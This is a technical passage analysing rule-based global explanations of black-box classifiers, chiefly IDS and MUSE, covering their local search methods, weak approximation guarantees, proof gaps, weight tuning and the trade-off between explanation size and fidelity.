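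### Smooth local search in IDS

IDS uses smooth local search, which Feige, Mirrokni and Vondrák developed for submodular functions in general. It keeps a working set of rules, initially empty, and judges each candidate by its average effect on random sets near the working set. The steps are:

1. Draw many random sets. Each rule in the working set enters a draw with probability 2/3, and every other candidate with probability 1/3.
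2. For each candidate, estimate how much the score differs, on average, between having the rule in the drawn set and not having it.
3. If some rule outside the working set raises the score by more than a small threshold, add it and start again from step 1.
4. Otherwise, if some rule inside the working set lowers the score by more than the threshold, remove it and start again.
5. When nothing changes, draw one last random set and return it.

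The last draw includes each rule in the working set with probability (1 + δ′)/2 and each other rule with probability (1 − δ′)/2, where δ′ is a parameter. IDS runs the whole procedure twice, with δ′ = 1/3 and δ′ = −1, and keeps the better result. The expected score of that result is at least about 2/5 of the maximum.

### Deletions and exchanges in MUSE

MUSE also limits the number of rules, their width and the number of descriptors, so Lakkaraju and colleagues use an approximate local search by Lee, Mirrokni and colleagues that can handle such limits. The search starts with the single best rule and keeps changing the set as long as each change raises the score by a tiny minimum factor. Each change is either a deletion, which removes one rule, or an exchange, which adds one rule and removes up to *k* others, where *k* is the number of limits. An exchange must be allowed to remove no rules,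 or the set could never grow. When no change raises the score enough, the search saves the result, removes its rules from the pool and starts again. After *k* + 1 rounds, it returns the best result.

The guarantee is 1/(*k* + 2 + 1/*k* + δ) of the maximum, where δ is a small positive number. With three limits this comes to just under 3/16, which Lakkaraju and colleagues round to 1/5. It requires each limit to be a matroid, a kind of constraint with three properties:

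- The empty set satisfies it.
- Every subset of a set that satisfies it also satisfies it.
- If two sets satisfy it and one is larger, some item from the larger set can join the smaller one without breaking the limit.

A cap on the number of rules is a matroid.

For the 100 patients, the search might go as follows, with single-level rules, all weights equal to 1 and the constants left out. The best single rule labels all non-smokers healthy. It covers 50 patients, mislabels eight and uses one predicate, so it scores 41. A second rule, which labels all smokers depressed, adds 35 and brings the total to 76. Exactly one rule now covers each patient. The search stops because a third rule would only add overlap and swapping rules would not raise the score. The final set has a fidelity of 78%.

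The result can change if the search adds rules in a different order. If it adds the inactive-smoker rule second, the total is 66. A rule that labels older smokers who exercise as depressed adds 5, and one that labels younger smokers who exercise as healthy adds 6, bringing the total to 77, the highest score any set of these candidates can reach. Fidelity is 86%. This set differs from the first result by only one point in score but by eight percentage points in fidelity. The search can't reach it from the first result because it would have to replace one rule with three, and an exchange adds only one at a time. Later rounds don't help because the non-smoker rule is no longer in the pool.

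### A guarantee that the empty set meets

Guarantees of 2/5 and 1/5 sound weak but useful. Some arithmetic shows that they say almost nothing about these objectives.

Suppose MUSE has 100 cases, ten candidate conditions on each level, conditions of at most three predicates, and equal weights of 1. There are *K* = 10 × 10 = 100 ways to pair an outer with an inner condition. The constants that turn MUSE's penalties into rewards are:

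| Term | Constant | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of predicates | 2*WK* | 600 |
| Feature overlap | *WK* | 300 |
| Rule overlap | *NK*² | 1,000,000 |
| Disagreement | *NK* | 10,000 |
| Total | | 1,010,900 |

An explanation with no rules has no penalties, so it scores 1,010,900. Only coverage can add to this, by at most 100, so no explanation can score more than 1,011,000. The empty explanation therefore reaches 99.99% of the maximum, and a guarantee of 1/5 does not rule it out.

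The guarantee doesn't rule out terrible explanations either. The MUSE experiments allowed at most 20 rules and five descriptors. An explanation could have 20 rules that each cover all 100 patients and are wrong about every one of them. Overlap subtracts 20 × 19 × 100 = 38,000 points from its score, disagreement subtracts 2,000, and predicates and feature overlap together subtract at most 420. The score is still above 970,000, or 96% of the maximum. With equal weights, every explanation within the experiments' limits meets the guarantee.

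Changing the weights rarely helps. In this example, the weight on coverage would have to be more than 40,000 times the other weights for the empty set to fall below 1/5 of the maximum. The imbalance is worse on real data because the largest constant grows with the square of *K*.

The IDS objective has the same weakness. With the 26 conjunctions from the 100 patients and equal weights, its constants add up to 137,904 and its maximum is at most 138,006. Choosing each of the 52 candidate rules at random with probability 1/3 gives an average score of about 136,700, which is 99% of the maximum and well above the guaranteed 2/5.

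### The random last step of smooth local search

Smooth local search can return a rule set too large for anyone to read, because its final step draws rules almost at random from the whole candidate pool. Suppose the pool has 1,000 candidates and the search settles on a working set of 12. With δ′ = 1/3, the final draw includes each of the 12 with probability 2/3 and each of the other 988 with probability 1/3, or about 337 rules on average. With δ′ = −1, the draw excludes all 12 and returns the other 988.

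On the 100 patients, the working set stays empty. Each patient satisfies 14 of the 52 candidates, so a rule added to a random third of the pool overlaps with more than four others, on average, for every patient it covers. With equal weights, this overlap lowers the score far more than the rule's correct coverage can raise it, so step 3 rejects every candidate. The first run returns about 17 randomly chosen rules, and the second returns all 52, with every condition assigned to both labels. Set A, which has two rules, scores higher than both.

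This behavior is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only an expected score, but it makes it unclear how Lakkaraju and colleagues obtained a set of 12 rules for six diseases. The first run returns at least a third of the pool on average, so 12 rules would be typical only for a pool of 36 or fewer, and six conjunctions with six labels each already produce 36. The second run returns 12 rules only if the working set contains all the other rules in the pool, which the overlap penalty makes very unlikely.

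The IDS paper does not say how many candidates it used. Its code may have returned the working set without the last random draw, or the rules may have come from another algorithm, since Filip and Kliegr found that the code released with the paper also includes a deterministic local search. Either explanation would fit the results of Zhang and Gionis, who ran the released code on up to several hundred candidates and got between 3 and 13 rules on average, far fewer than a third of a pool that size. The 2/5 guarantee is for the algorithm with the random draw, so it would not apply to a set obtained without it.

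### Two gaps in the proof for MUSE

MUSE's guarantee requires the limits to be matroids and the objective to be submodular. Small counterexamples show that neither is always true.

First, the limit on the number of descriptors is not a matroid. Suppose an explanation may use at most two descriptors. One set has two rules, one under "age ≥ 50" and the other under "age < 50". Another set has three rules, all under "smokes = yes". Both sets respect the limit. In a matroid, some rule from the larger set could be added to the smaller one without breaking the limit, but here any of those rules would add a third descriptor. Lakkaraju and colleagues spell out the argument only for the limit on the number of rules, where it is correct, and state that the other limits have the same property. The limit on width does, since it only removes candidates that are too wide.

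The second counterexample concerns feature overlap, which counts the features that each distinct descriptor shares with each inner condition. Take three rules:

- Rule 1: under "smokes = yes", if age ≥ 50, then depressed.
- Rule 2: under "age ≥ 50", if exercises = yes, then healthy.
- Rule 3: under "age ≥ 50", if exercises = no, then depressed.

Rule 1 alone has a feature overlap of zero. Adding rule 3 brings in the descriptor "age ≥ 50", which shares a feature with the inner condition of rule 1, so feature overlap rises to 1. Rules 1 and 2 together already have a feature overlap of 1, because rule 2 brings in the same descriptor, and adding rule 3 leaves it at 1. Rule 3 therefore lowers the score by one point when added to the smaller set but leaves it unchanged when added to the larger one, which is the reverse of what submodularity requires.

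The other terms do not offset this, because in both cases rule 3 adds two predicates, 30 points of rule overlap, ten newly covered patients and four disagreements. The whole objective is therefore not submodular if feature overlap has any positive weight. The published proof assumes that a new rule adds at least as much feature overlap to a larger set as to a smaller one, so it misses the case where the larger set already has the rule's descriptor.

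### Repairs

The feature overlap term is easy to make submodular by comparing each inner condition only with its own descriptor, because every rule then adds a fixed amount. This comparison is also closer to the metric's purpose of keeping the two levels distinct.

Handling the limit on descriptors takes more computing time. The user can fix a choice of descriptors, run the search with only those, and repeat for every other choice. With ten candidate descriptors, this takes 45 runs for a limit of two and 252 for a limit of five. Within each run, the only remaining constraint is the cap on the number of rules, and the formula for the guarantee improves from about 3/16 to about 1/4.

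These repairs restore the proof, but the large constants still make the guarantee uninformative. Smaller constants are possible, since an explanation with at most 20 rules can't have penalties of more than 40,420 in the example above. But the empty set would still score 99.8% of the maximum. Zhang and Gionis point out that a later algorithm by Buchbinder and colleagues raises the guaranteed fraction of the maximum from 2/5 to 1/2 for objectives like that of IDS, but the empty set meets that guarantee too.

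Measuring the gain over the empty set is a more useful check. In the example with 100 patients, no explanation can gain more than the 100 points available for coverage. The two-rule explanation found earlier gains 76, so it has at least 76% of the largest possible gain. The largest possible gain is actually 77, so the true figure is 99%. This bound requires no theorem and applies to the result of any search method, including one with no guarantee.

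Local search is still a reasonable heuristic. Each change it accepts raises the score, and when it stops, no single deletion or exchange would raise the score by more than the minimum factor. It also works with any metric a user adds. Starting it from several sets and keeping the best result would help in cases like the one above, where the order of the steps determined whether fidelity was 78% or 86%.

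### How long the search takes

The IDS paper reports that the method can learn from hundreds of thousands of cases in a few minutes. Others have not been able to reproduce this. Filip and Kliegr wrote their own version of IDS, called PyIDS, because of limitations in the released code. On the iris dataset, which has 150 flowers of three species, PyIDS took about four seconds with 35 candidate rules, several orders of magnitude less than the released code. On public datasets about as large as those in the IDS paper, both programs needed too much computation to be practical. Filip and Kliegr could not repeat the original experiments because the datasets used in them are not public.

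The number of candidates matters more than the number of cases. PyIDS computes in advance which cases each rule covers and how much each pair of rules overlaps. Adding cases then barely affected its running time in the tests, but the stored overlaps grow with the square of the number of candidates. Smooth local search adds more work because it re-estimates the effect of every candidate each time it changes the working set. *evalIDS.py*, a benchmark script for PyIDS, passes only 50 candidates to the search because, according to a comment in the code, the optimization is too slow for more. Filip and Kliegr also found that repeated runs of smooth local search can return quite different sets, which is expected because its last step is random. This makes the weights harder to tune, since a change in the result may be due to chance.

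Lakkaraju and colleagues give no running times for MUSE, but a rough count suggests that running time depends heavily on the size of the candidate pool. If Apriori finds 1,000 conjunctions and there are two labels, MUSE has two million candidate triples. For an explanation with 20 rules, there are 1,351 ways to remove up to three. Confirming that no exchange helps could then take about 2.7 billion comparisons. Restricting the outer conditions to a few features the user chooses makes the pool much smaller.

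The 2023 patent replaces local search with a single pass through the candidates. It keeps two sets, one that starts empty and one that starts with every candidate. For each rule, it calculates how much the first set's score would change if the rule were added, and how much the second set's score would change if the rule were removed. It then makes one of these two changes at random, with probabilities that depend on the score changes. By the end, the two sets are the same. The method looks up most of the counts in a stored tree instead of recomputing them, and the patent describes it as suitable for datasets of more than a million points.

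### Finding the smallest exact set

Other work drops the weighted objective and looks for the smallest decision set that matches every label in the data. In *A Scalable Two Stage Approach to Computing Optimal Decision Sets*, Ignatiev, Lam and colleagues (2021) solve this problem exactly with tools from logic and integer programming.

Their first stage lists useful rules for one class at a time. A rule qualifies if it covers at least one case of the class, covers no case of any other class, and would break one of these conditions if any predicate were removed. They find the rules with a MaxSAT solver, which satisfies every strict logical requirement and as many optional ones as it can. The first two conditions are strict. Each optional requirement is to leave out one predicate, so the solver finds the shortest rules first. After each rule, they add a requirement that later rules cover some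 case that this one does not. This reduced the average pool from about 19,600 rules to 564. They need no support threshold, so a rule for a very small group can enter the pool.

The second stage picks the smallest set of rules that covers every case. This is the set cover problem, which integer programming solvers handle well. The user can minimize either the number of rules or the total number of predicates.

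Ignatiev and colleagues ran the method on 1,065 datasets with up to 67,557 cases, allowing 30 minutes for each. It found a provably smallest set for 802 datasets when minimizing rules and for 800 when minimizing predicates. The best earlier exact method, which encodes the whole decision set as one logical formula, solved 578. On datasets that both methods solved, minimizing predicates gave sets with 62 predicates on average, against 116 for the earlier method, which minimized only the number of rules. Ignatiev and colleagues also report that the earlier method had significantly outperformed the smooth local search of IDS.

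The method requires data without contradictions, so it drops cases until those with identical features have the same label. Of the 100 patients, it drops the 12 who have the less common label in their row. The smallest exact set for the other 88 has six rules: one "depressed" rule for each pair of risk factors, and one "healthy" rule for each pair of missing risk factors. It has 12 predicates, four fewer than the six rules that never overlap. However, 30 patients satisfy three rules each. These overlapping rules always agree, because an exact set can't give two labels to a case in the data, but the method doesn't limit overlap, which Ignatiev and colleagues leave to future work.

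Exact agreement suits black boxes in that they normally give the same label to identical inputs, so contradictions arise only if the explanation leaves out features or merges values into ranges. But matching a complicated black box everywhere takes many rules, and some of the smallest exact sets in these experiments had thousands of predicates. *Computing Optimal Decision Sets with SAT* (2020) therefore includes a sparse version, which penalizes size and accepts some errors to get a shorter set. According to Ignatiev and colleagues, sparse sets are much easier to compute but less accurate on new cases.

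### Rewarding rules for being different

Zhang and Gionis keep a weighted objective but simplify it to two terms, quality and diversity:

*Q*(*R*) + λ*d*(*R*), with at most *b* rules.

Quality is a sum over rules. A rule scores well if the mix of labels among the cases it covers differs strongly from the mix in the whole dataset and it labels many cases correctly. Diversity is a sum over pairs of rules. The distance between two rules is 1 minus the ratio of the number of cases both cover to the number at least one covers. The inactive-smoker and older-smoker rules share 15 patients and cover 40 between them, so their distance is 1 − 15/40 = 0.625. The inactive-smoker and exercise rules share no patients, so their distance is 1.

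They also replace Apriori with random sampling. To propose a rule for a class, their algorithm picks one uncovered case with the right label, one uncovered case with a different label, and one case that earlier rules already cover. It then picks a random combination of the first case's features that neither of the other two has in full. These rules tend to cover new cases of the right class and avoid the rest. After each round of sampling, the algorithm adds the candidate that most improves a version of the objective with half the weight on quality. Finally, it reruns the selection on all the candidates it has sampled.

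The result always scores at least half as much as the best selection from those candidates. The empty set scores zero here, so this guarantee rules it out, but the guarantee is still weak. Zhang and Gionis set λ to the highest quality they find in a preliminary sample of rules. If no rule exceeds that quality, 48 rules can score at most 48λ for quality but up to 1,128λ for the distances between their 1,128 pairs. Any 48 rules with an average distance of about 0.52 would then reach half the maximum total, even if their quality were zero.

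The experiments are more informative than the guarantee. The table gives average results on "cardio", a dataset of 2,126 cases in three classes. Balanced accuracy is the average of the per-class accuracies, so always guessing the same class scores 0.33.

| Method | Rules | Conditions per rule | Balanced accuracy | Cases under several rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CBA | 100 | 4.8 | 0.56 | 1,424 |
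| CN2 | 48 | 3.9 | 0.41 | 1,695 |
| IDS | 3 | 1.0 | 0.33 | 1,377 |
| Diverse Rule Sets | 48 | 9.3 | 0.71 | 81 |

IDS produced three very short rules that did no better than guessing. The rules also covered nearly the same cases, with an average distance of 0.13, although IDS penalizes overlap. Zhang and Gionis attribute its unstable results to the difficulty of tuning seven weights. They have no IDS results for their two largest datasets, which contain about 7,000 and 16,000 cases.

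Diverse Rule Sets was much more accurate and had little overlap, but its rules had more than nine conditions each. Forty-eight rules of that length contain about 450 conditions, far too many for someone who wants an overview of a black box. Zhang and Gionis suggest lowering λ to get shorter rules, though this increases overlap.

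## Setting the weights and size limits

A search can trade fidelity against simplicity only if the user specifies how much simplicity matters. MUSE offers two controls for this. A weight sets how much fidelity can be lost to simplify the explanation, such as half a percentage point for each predicate removed. A limit, such as 20 rules, excludes every explanation that exceeds it and has no effect on the rest. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) states the design goal for surrogates as a weighted sum of fidelity and simplicity, with a single weight between them, but some reasonable explanations will not be selected at any value of that weight.

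### Explanations that no weight selects

Suppose a search can choose among three explanations of some black box.

| Explanation | Predicates | Fidelity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short | 3 | 80% |
| Medium | 8 | 82% |
| Long | 10 | 86% |

If each predicate lowers the score by λ percentage points, the scores are 80 − 3λ, 82 − 8λ and 86 − 10λ. The medium explanation scores higher than the short one only when λ is below 0.4, and higher than the long one only when λ is above 2, so it never scores highest. The long explanation scores highest up to λ ≈ 0.86, and the short one does after that. A limit of eight predicates, by contrast, excludes the long explanation and leaves the medium one with the highest fidelity.

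On a graph of fidelity against number of predicates, the medium explanation lies below the straight line between the other two. That line passes through 84.3% fidelity at eight predicates. Maximizing a weighted sum never selects an explanation below such a line, even if no other explanation is both shorter and more faithful.

The better control depends on why the user wants a short explanation. If only eight conditions fit on a printed card, a limit is right. If the user just prefers shorter explanations, a weight works better, because the medium explanation uses five extra predicates to gain two points of fidelity, when another two predicates would add four more points.

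The size limit has to apply during the search. Varying λ in a weighted search produces only the short and the long explanation, so checking afterwards for at most eight predicates leaves only the short one.

### How Lakkaraju and colleagues tuned MUSE and IDS

MUSE applies its limits during the search (in the experiments, 20 rules, seven predicates per condition and five descriptors). Lakkaraju and colleagues tuned the weights on a validation set, 5% of the data that they had set aside. All five weights start at 100. The procedure lowers one weight at a time, holding the others constant, until the explanation fails one of three conditions on the validation set:

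- At least 95% of cases satisfy some rule.
- At most 5% of cases satisfy more than one rule.
- The explanation matches the black box on at least 85% of cases.

The paper appears to state the third condition backwards. As written, tuning stops when the labels "do not match those of the black box for more than 85%" of cases, which on the most natural reading would allow a fidelity of 15%.

Only the ratios between weights affect which explanation scores highest, so starting them all at 100 is the same as starting them all at 1. To illustrate the procedure on the 100 patients, the table lists the best single-level explanations in which exactly one rule covers each patient.

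| Rules | Predicates | Fidelity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 5 | 80% |
| 4 | 9 | 86% |
| 6 | 16 | 88% |

With equal weights, the four-rule explanation scores highest and meets all three conditions. If the weight on coverage falls below 50, the search improves the score by dropping the rule for older smokers who exercise. Coverage is then 90%, so tuning stops.

Lowering the weight on predicates has a different effect. Nothing changes until it falls below about 29, when the best explanation jumps from four rules to six. The six rules also meet all three conditions, so the weight can keep falling to zero. (No weight on predicates selects the three-rule explanation, for the same reason as in the first example.)

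None of the three conditions concerns size, so once the weight on predicates is low, only the hard limits keep an explanation short. Those limits are loose, because 20 rules with up to 14 predicates each could contain 280 predicates. The paper also doesn't give the order in which the weights fall or the size of each step, and both can affect the result.

For IDS, Lakkaraju and colleagues used a different procedure. They adjusted one weight at a time to maximize predictive performance on a 5% validation set, and accepted only decision sets within these bounds:

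- a fraction overlap of at most 0.10
- at most 15% of cases under no rule
- at most ten predicates per rule on average
- at most 15 rules
- at least one rule for every class

These bounds do restrict size, but they apply after the search, so they can't recover an explanation that the weights skip.

### What short rules cost IDS

The table gives the full results of the tests in which Lakkaraju and colleagues removed terms from the IDS objective. It also gives results for three other rule learners on the same medical records: Bayesian Decision Lists (BDL), CBA and CN2. The performance measure is AUC, the area under the ROC curve. For one class, this is the probability, as a percentage, that the model ranks a random case of that class above a random case outside it. Guessing scores 50 and a perfect ranking scores 100.

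| Method | AUC | Fraction overlap | Share under no rule | Predicates per rule | Rules | Share of classes with a rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full IDS | 61.19 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 3.17 | 12 | 1.00 |
| IDS without precision | 51.26 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 3.19 | 12 | 1.00 |
| IDS without recall | 53.38 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 3.18 | 11 | 1.00 |
| IDS without overlap terms | 61.02 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 3.54 | 11 | 1.00 |
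| IDS without conciseness | 63.64 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 6.88 | 14 | 1.00 |
| IDS without class term | 59.28 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 3.09 | 10 | 0.83 |
| BDL | 59.18 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 8.46 | 11 | 0.67 |
| CBA | 63.03 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 8.60 | 32 | 1.00 |
| CN2 | 64.78 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 9.78 | 38 | 1.00 |

Removing the conciseness terms raised AUC by about 2.5 points, but it made the rules more than twice as long and increased the total number of predicates in the set from about 38 to 96. Removing the overlap terms left AUC almost unchanged and raised fraction overlap from 0.09 to 0.16.

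CN2 had the highest AUC, but it used about 370 predicates, nearly ten times as many as IDS. The lengths for BDL and CBA include the conditions of earlier rules in the list, so their totals aren't comparable. IDS without conciseness slightly outperformed CBA with fewer than half as many rules. This suggests IDS trails CBA mainly because it favors short rules, rather than because its search is poor. On the bail and school records, full IDS was only 1.2 points behind CN2.

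These experiments give a rough estimate of how much predictive performance is lost for simplicity, but they don't show how that loss changes as the weight varies. Each one compares a tuned weight with a weight of zero, on one dataset, using a randomized search. They also measure the prediction of true labels, and the loss in fidelity to a black box could be quite different.

### The fidelity curves for BETA and MUSE

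The later papers do plot fidelity against size. Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a five-layer neural network on the depression records and explained it with MUSE, IDS, BDL and LIME-DS, a variant of LIME they built for the comparison. LIME is a well-known method for local explanations that fits a linear model to the black box's behavior around one case. LIME-DS fits a decision set instead.

MUSE and IDS gave the best fidelity for a given number of rules. MUSE reached about 80% fidelity with an average of ten predicates per rule, while the other methods needed at least 20.

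The BETA paper describes the same comparison, with the same data, network depth and rival methods, but reports about 85% fidelity at ten predicates per rule. BETA and MUSE have the same objective, and neither paper explains the difference in fidelity. BETA also needed fewer regions than LIME, reaching about 85% fidelity with five region descriptors, whereas LIME needed about 20 local models.

A rule with ten predicates is long; the rule about men under 50 in the published BETA explanation has five. *A Quantitative Evaluation of Global, Rule-Based Explanations of Post-Hoc, Model Agnostic Methods* (Vilone and Longo, 2021) reports that REFNE, an older rule extractor, allowed at most three conditions per rule because its developers considered longer rules unintelligible. By that standard, the curves show only that MUSE reaches 80% with rules that are still unreadable, but less so than its rivals'.

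The competing methods may also have performed poorly partly because of how they were tuned. Lakkaraju and colleagues set the weights of IDS with MUSE's procedure, which doesn't constrain size. In 2016, IDS produced rules with about three predicates under its own bounds, although it was run on different data and predicted true labels rather than a classifier's output.

### Does a larger explanation buy more fidelity?

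Other researchers have found MUSE much less faithful. *Information-theoretic Evolution of Model Agnostic Global Explanations* (Verma, Puri and colleagues, 2021) introduces a rival method, MAGIX, and compares it with MUSE on ten public datasets. The researchers tuned MUSE's weights for fidelity, trying values between 0 and 1,000. From each method's output, they built explanations of 5, 10, 15 and 20 rules, at each step adding the rule that most raised fidelity on a validation set. The table gives fidelity in percent for five of the datasets. "Frequent rules" are rules that Apriori mined from the black box's labels, without MUSE's objective.

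| Dataset | Classes | MUSE, 5 rules | MUSE, 20 rules | Frequent rules, 20 | MAGIX, 20 rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tic-Tac-Toe | 2 | 80.2 | 89.1 | 90.9 | 92.2 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 75.8 | 76.5 | 81.6 | 98.0 |
| Wi-Fi | 4 | 60.5 | 66.8 | 93.5 | 95.0 |
| Forest | 6 | 18.5 | 19.8 | 19.7 | 71.8 |
| Chess | 17 | 24.9 | 28.1 | 67.8 | 76.5 |

Quadrupling the number of rules raised MUSE's fidelity by at most nine points on each of the ten datasets, so the limit on rules was not holding it back. The candidate pool can't be the whole problem either, because the frequent rules also come from Apriori and, with 20 rules, had higher fidelity than MUSE on nine of the ten datasets. The remaining possible causes are the objective, its weights and the search.

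The test put MUSE at a disadvantage in two ways. Verma and colleagues gave it no default label, so every case its rules didn't cover counted as an error. They also didn't measure overlap between rules, which MUSE avoids at some loss of fidelity.

Anchors depends much more on size. For a single case, it finds a rule that nearly guarantees the black box's label, and a global explanation can combine many such rules. *CFIRE* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2025) compared Anchors with the paper's own method, also called CFIRE, on 700 neural networks, 50 for each of 14 datasets. With as many rules as CFIRE used, Anchors failed on 564 networks, meaning that some class had no rule or that precision was no better than chance. Without a limit it failed on only 65, but its explanations were 2.2 times as large on average. On one credit dataset, raising the number of rules from 14 to 68 increased its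 F1 score against the black box's labels from 0.56 to 0.89. CFIRE scored 0.86 with 14 rules, so most of the extra rules made up for Anchors being a less efficient method.

The same experiment shows why a size limit that suits one black box may not suit another. The 50 networks for the credit data were about equally accurate, but the number of rules CFIRE used to explain each network averaged 14, with a standard deviation of 10.6.

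Vilone and Longo applied five rule extractors to neural networks trained on 15 datasets. C4.5Rule-PANE had the highest fidelity on every dataset, but it never used fewer than 397 rules and once used 150,534. TREPAN never used more than nine. On census records with two income classes, C4.5Rule-PANE reached 98% fidelity with 1,152 rules and TREPAN reached 90% with nine. On images of the 26 capital letters, C4.5Rule-PANE reached 80% with 13,826 rules and TREPAN reached 15% with four. A small rule set can reach high fidelity when there are two classes, but with 26 it has too few rules to predict every class.

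Vilone and Longo suspected a general trade-off between size and quality, but the correlations in their data did not confirm it. Some explanations were both huge and unfaithful, such as the 103,187 rules that REFNE produced on forest data, which matched the network on only 46% of cases. But these correlations mix different datasets and methods, so they are weak evidence of what happens when one method is allowed a larger explanation of the same black box. A statistical test also found no extractor consistently best across their eight metrics, which is unsurprising since small explanations score better on some metrics and faithful ones on others.

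A looser size limit can even reduce fidelity. *Right Labels, Wrong Reasons* (2026) plots the fidelity of several surrogates against the number of features they may use. The decision trees were most faithful with a small number of features. With more, they overfitted the training labels and became less faithful on new cases.

Newer methods can produce smaller and more faithful explanations than their rivals, though not always short ones. In *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026) explain a classifier for items in a network, such as research papers linked by citations. They compare their method, AXSGC, with the earlier LogicXGNN. Both extract rules from decision trees with at most 12 levels.

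| Citation data | AXSGC fidelity | AXSGC rules | LogicXGNN fidelity | LogicXGNN rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora | 90.7% | 77 | 78.6% | 318 |
| Citeseer | 83.5% | 72 | 76.6% | 445 |
| PubMed | 99.9% | 31 | 69.7% | 153 |

The 77 rules for Cora have about eight conditions each, or 620 in total, so even with the limit on depth, the rule set is too long to read in one sitting. But the ten broadest rules cover 80% of the papers, compared with 35% for LogicXGNN, so a reader can learn a good deal from those ten.

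AXSGC also has access to the classifier's internal weights, which a decision-set explanation of a black box lacks. It uses them to find the features that were enough to fix the classifier's label for each paper, and its conditions refer to those features. This probably makes high fidelity easier to reach, because the features are chosen using the label that the rules then have to predict.

### An order of decisions

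The evidence favors settling size first and using weights last.

1. Set hard limits from what the reader can use. Limit the total number of predicates in a rule, counting outer and inner conditions together, as well as the number of rules. If the black box has many classes, allow at least one rule for each.
2. Set minimums for coverage and for fidelity on each label, and a maximum for the share of cases under several rules. Write each one as a statement about the explanation, such as "matches the black box on at least 85% of cases", so that nobody can read it backwards.
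3. Run the search at several size limits and measure fidelity on cases it did not use. Stop where a larger limit adds little or starts to hurt. For the 100 patients, going from five predicates to nine adds six points, but going from nine to 16 adds only two, so nine is a sensible choice.
4. Use weights to choose among the explanations that remain, for example to penalize contradictions more than repetition. Try several values and repeat the search for each, since a weight may have no effect over a wide range and then change the whole explanation.
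5. If nothing within the limits meets the minimums, look at the candidate rules and the search before raising the limits. If only a large explanation is faithful enough, *Context-Adaptive Inference* recommends adding a readable summary to it. The user could also explain a smaller part of the population.
6. Measure the final fidelity on a third set of cases, which neither the search nor the tuning has used. Repeat the whole process when the black box changes.

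## Tailoring the explanation to the groups a user asks about

BETA and MUSE let users name the features they care about, in case a general explanation leaves them out. In the BETA paper, Lakkaraju and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to compare patients over 50 with patients under 30.

### How customization works

When the user names some features, MUSE keeps only the outer conditions that use no other features. The inner conditions still come from the full list, and the objective, the limits and the search stay the same.

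If a user asks about age in the example of the 100 patients, only two of the 26 outer conditions remain, "age ≥ 50" and "age < 50", and the number of candidate triples falls from 1,352 to 104. If the user asks about both smoking and exercise, eight outer conditions (four single predicates and four pairs) and 416 triples remain.

The feature-overlap term then discourages inner rules from reusing the named features but doesn't forbid it, and the penalty is weak on large datasets. Suppose an explanation has one group aged 50 or over and one under 50. With equal weights, mentioning age in an inner rule adds a penalty of three points, two for feature overlap and one for the extra predicate. A condition that removes four disagreements outweighs that penalty, and among the 33,000 people in the depression records many conditions would remove more. Some repetition is also useful. If the black box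 changes its behavior again at 70, an inner rule that mentions age is the natural place to describe the change.

### What a grouping costs

Set C is already grouped by age. All four of its rules use age, so the grouping adds no predicates to their total of ten. Grouping by smoking or by exercise instead can give the same labels, and the same 86% fidelity, also with four rules and ten predicates.

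If a doctor names gender, which this black box ignores, each of the four rules has to appear once for men and once for women, and age moves into the inner conditions. The explanation grows to eight rules and 28 predicates, but fidelity stays at 86%. MUSE cannot state a shared rule just once because the formal definition requires every rule to have an outer condition.

The repetition answers the doctor's question, since it means that gender makes no difference as far as the explanation shows. But the explanation mislabels 14 patients. If 50 of the patients were women and all 14 errors were among them, fidelity would be 72% for women and 100% for men, and the doctor should suspect that the rules miss something about women.

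The search may not return these eight rules. With equal weights and no named features, the best four-rule explanation (86% fidelity) scored only one point higher than a two-rule one (78%). If men and women are spread evenly over the table, naming gender doubles the number of rules in both explanations and adds a predicate to each rule. The simpler explanation then scores ten points higher, and choosing it lowers fidelity to 78%. Unless the weights are retuned first, comparing a general explanation with a customized one will therefore mix the effect of the grouping with the effect of cruder rules.

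Naming many features at once can also create more groups than the explanation can describe separately. Three yes/no features define eight full combinations, but the MUSE experiments allowed only five descriptors, so the search has to merge some groups or leave them out.

### The experiment with simulated users

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested customization by randomly choosing features of interest 100 times. The rival methods could not take such input, so the researchers adapted two of them, IDS and BDL, by splitting the data by every combination of the chosen features' values and running each method separately on each part. Choosing exercise and smoking, for example, gives four parts.

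At the same fidelity, MUSE needed 22.02% fewer rules than the IDS variant and 38.39% fewer than the BDL variant. If MUSE used 20 rules, the IDS variant would need about 26 and the BDL variant about 32. MUSE's rules were also narrower on average, by 17.53% compared with the IDS variant and 26.28% compared with the BDL variant.

Much of the reduction in rules probably comes from merging groups, which the adapted methods couldn't do. Splitting the 100 patients by smoking and exercise gives four groups, and covering everyone takes at least one rule for each. Smokers who exercise need a second rule because their label depends on age, which makes five rules for a fidelity of 86%. A joint search can get the same fidelity with four rules by treating all 50 non-smokers as one group, since the black box labels 42 of them healthy.

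So the experiment supports choosing groups and rules together over fitting each group separately. It provides little evidence about how well customization serves users, because no user chose any of the features. Even in the study that gave customized explanations to 11 people, the researchers picked the features to match each question. People ask about a feature for a reason, such as a worry about discrimination, and may often name one that the black box ignores, which is when grouping harms the explanation most. The paper also doesn't compare the sizes of customized and uncustomized MUSE explanations, so we don't know how much a typical request adds to an explanation's length.

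### What the user cannot ask for

Users choose features but not thresholds. If the data preparation split age only at 50, a user who names age can't answer the question the BETA paper raises about patients under 30. A programmer would have to add "age < 30" to the candidate list by hand.

Users also cannot specify that some features are harder to understand than others, as a laboratory value might be harder to understand than age. Lakkaraju and colleagues suggest adding this option in future work.

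A more basic difficulty is that users have to know which features to ask about. A dataset with 20 features has 190 pairs and 1,140 triples a user could name, and any of them may contain a surprising interaction. Trying several groupings helps and makes the user less dependent on whoever picked the first one.

Small groups may not get their own explanations, whichever features the user names, because outer conditions must still meet the 1% support threshold. For example, seven yes/no features define 128 groups, which contain about 0.8% of cases on average.

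### Fidelity for each group

A customized explanation encourages users to compare groups, but the comparison is only as reliable as the explanation's fidelity within each group. Set C matches the black box on 86% of patients overall, but this figure varies a lot between groups.

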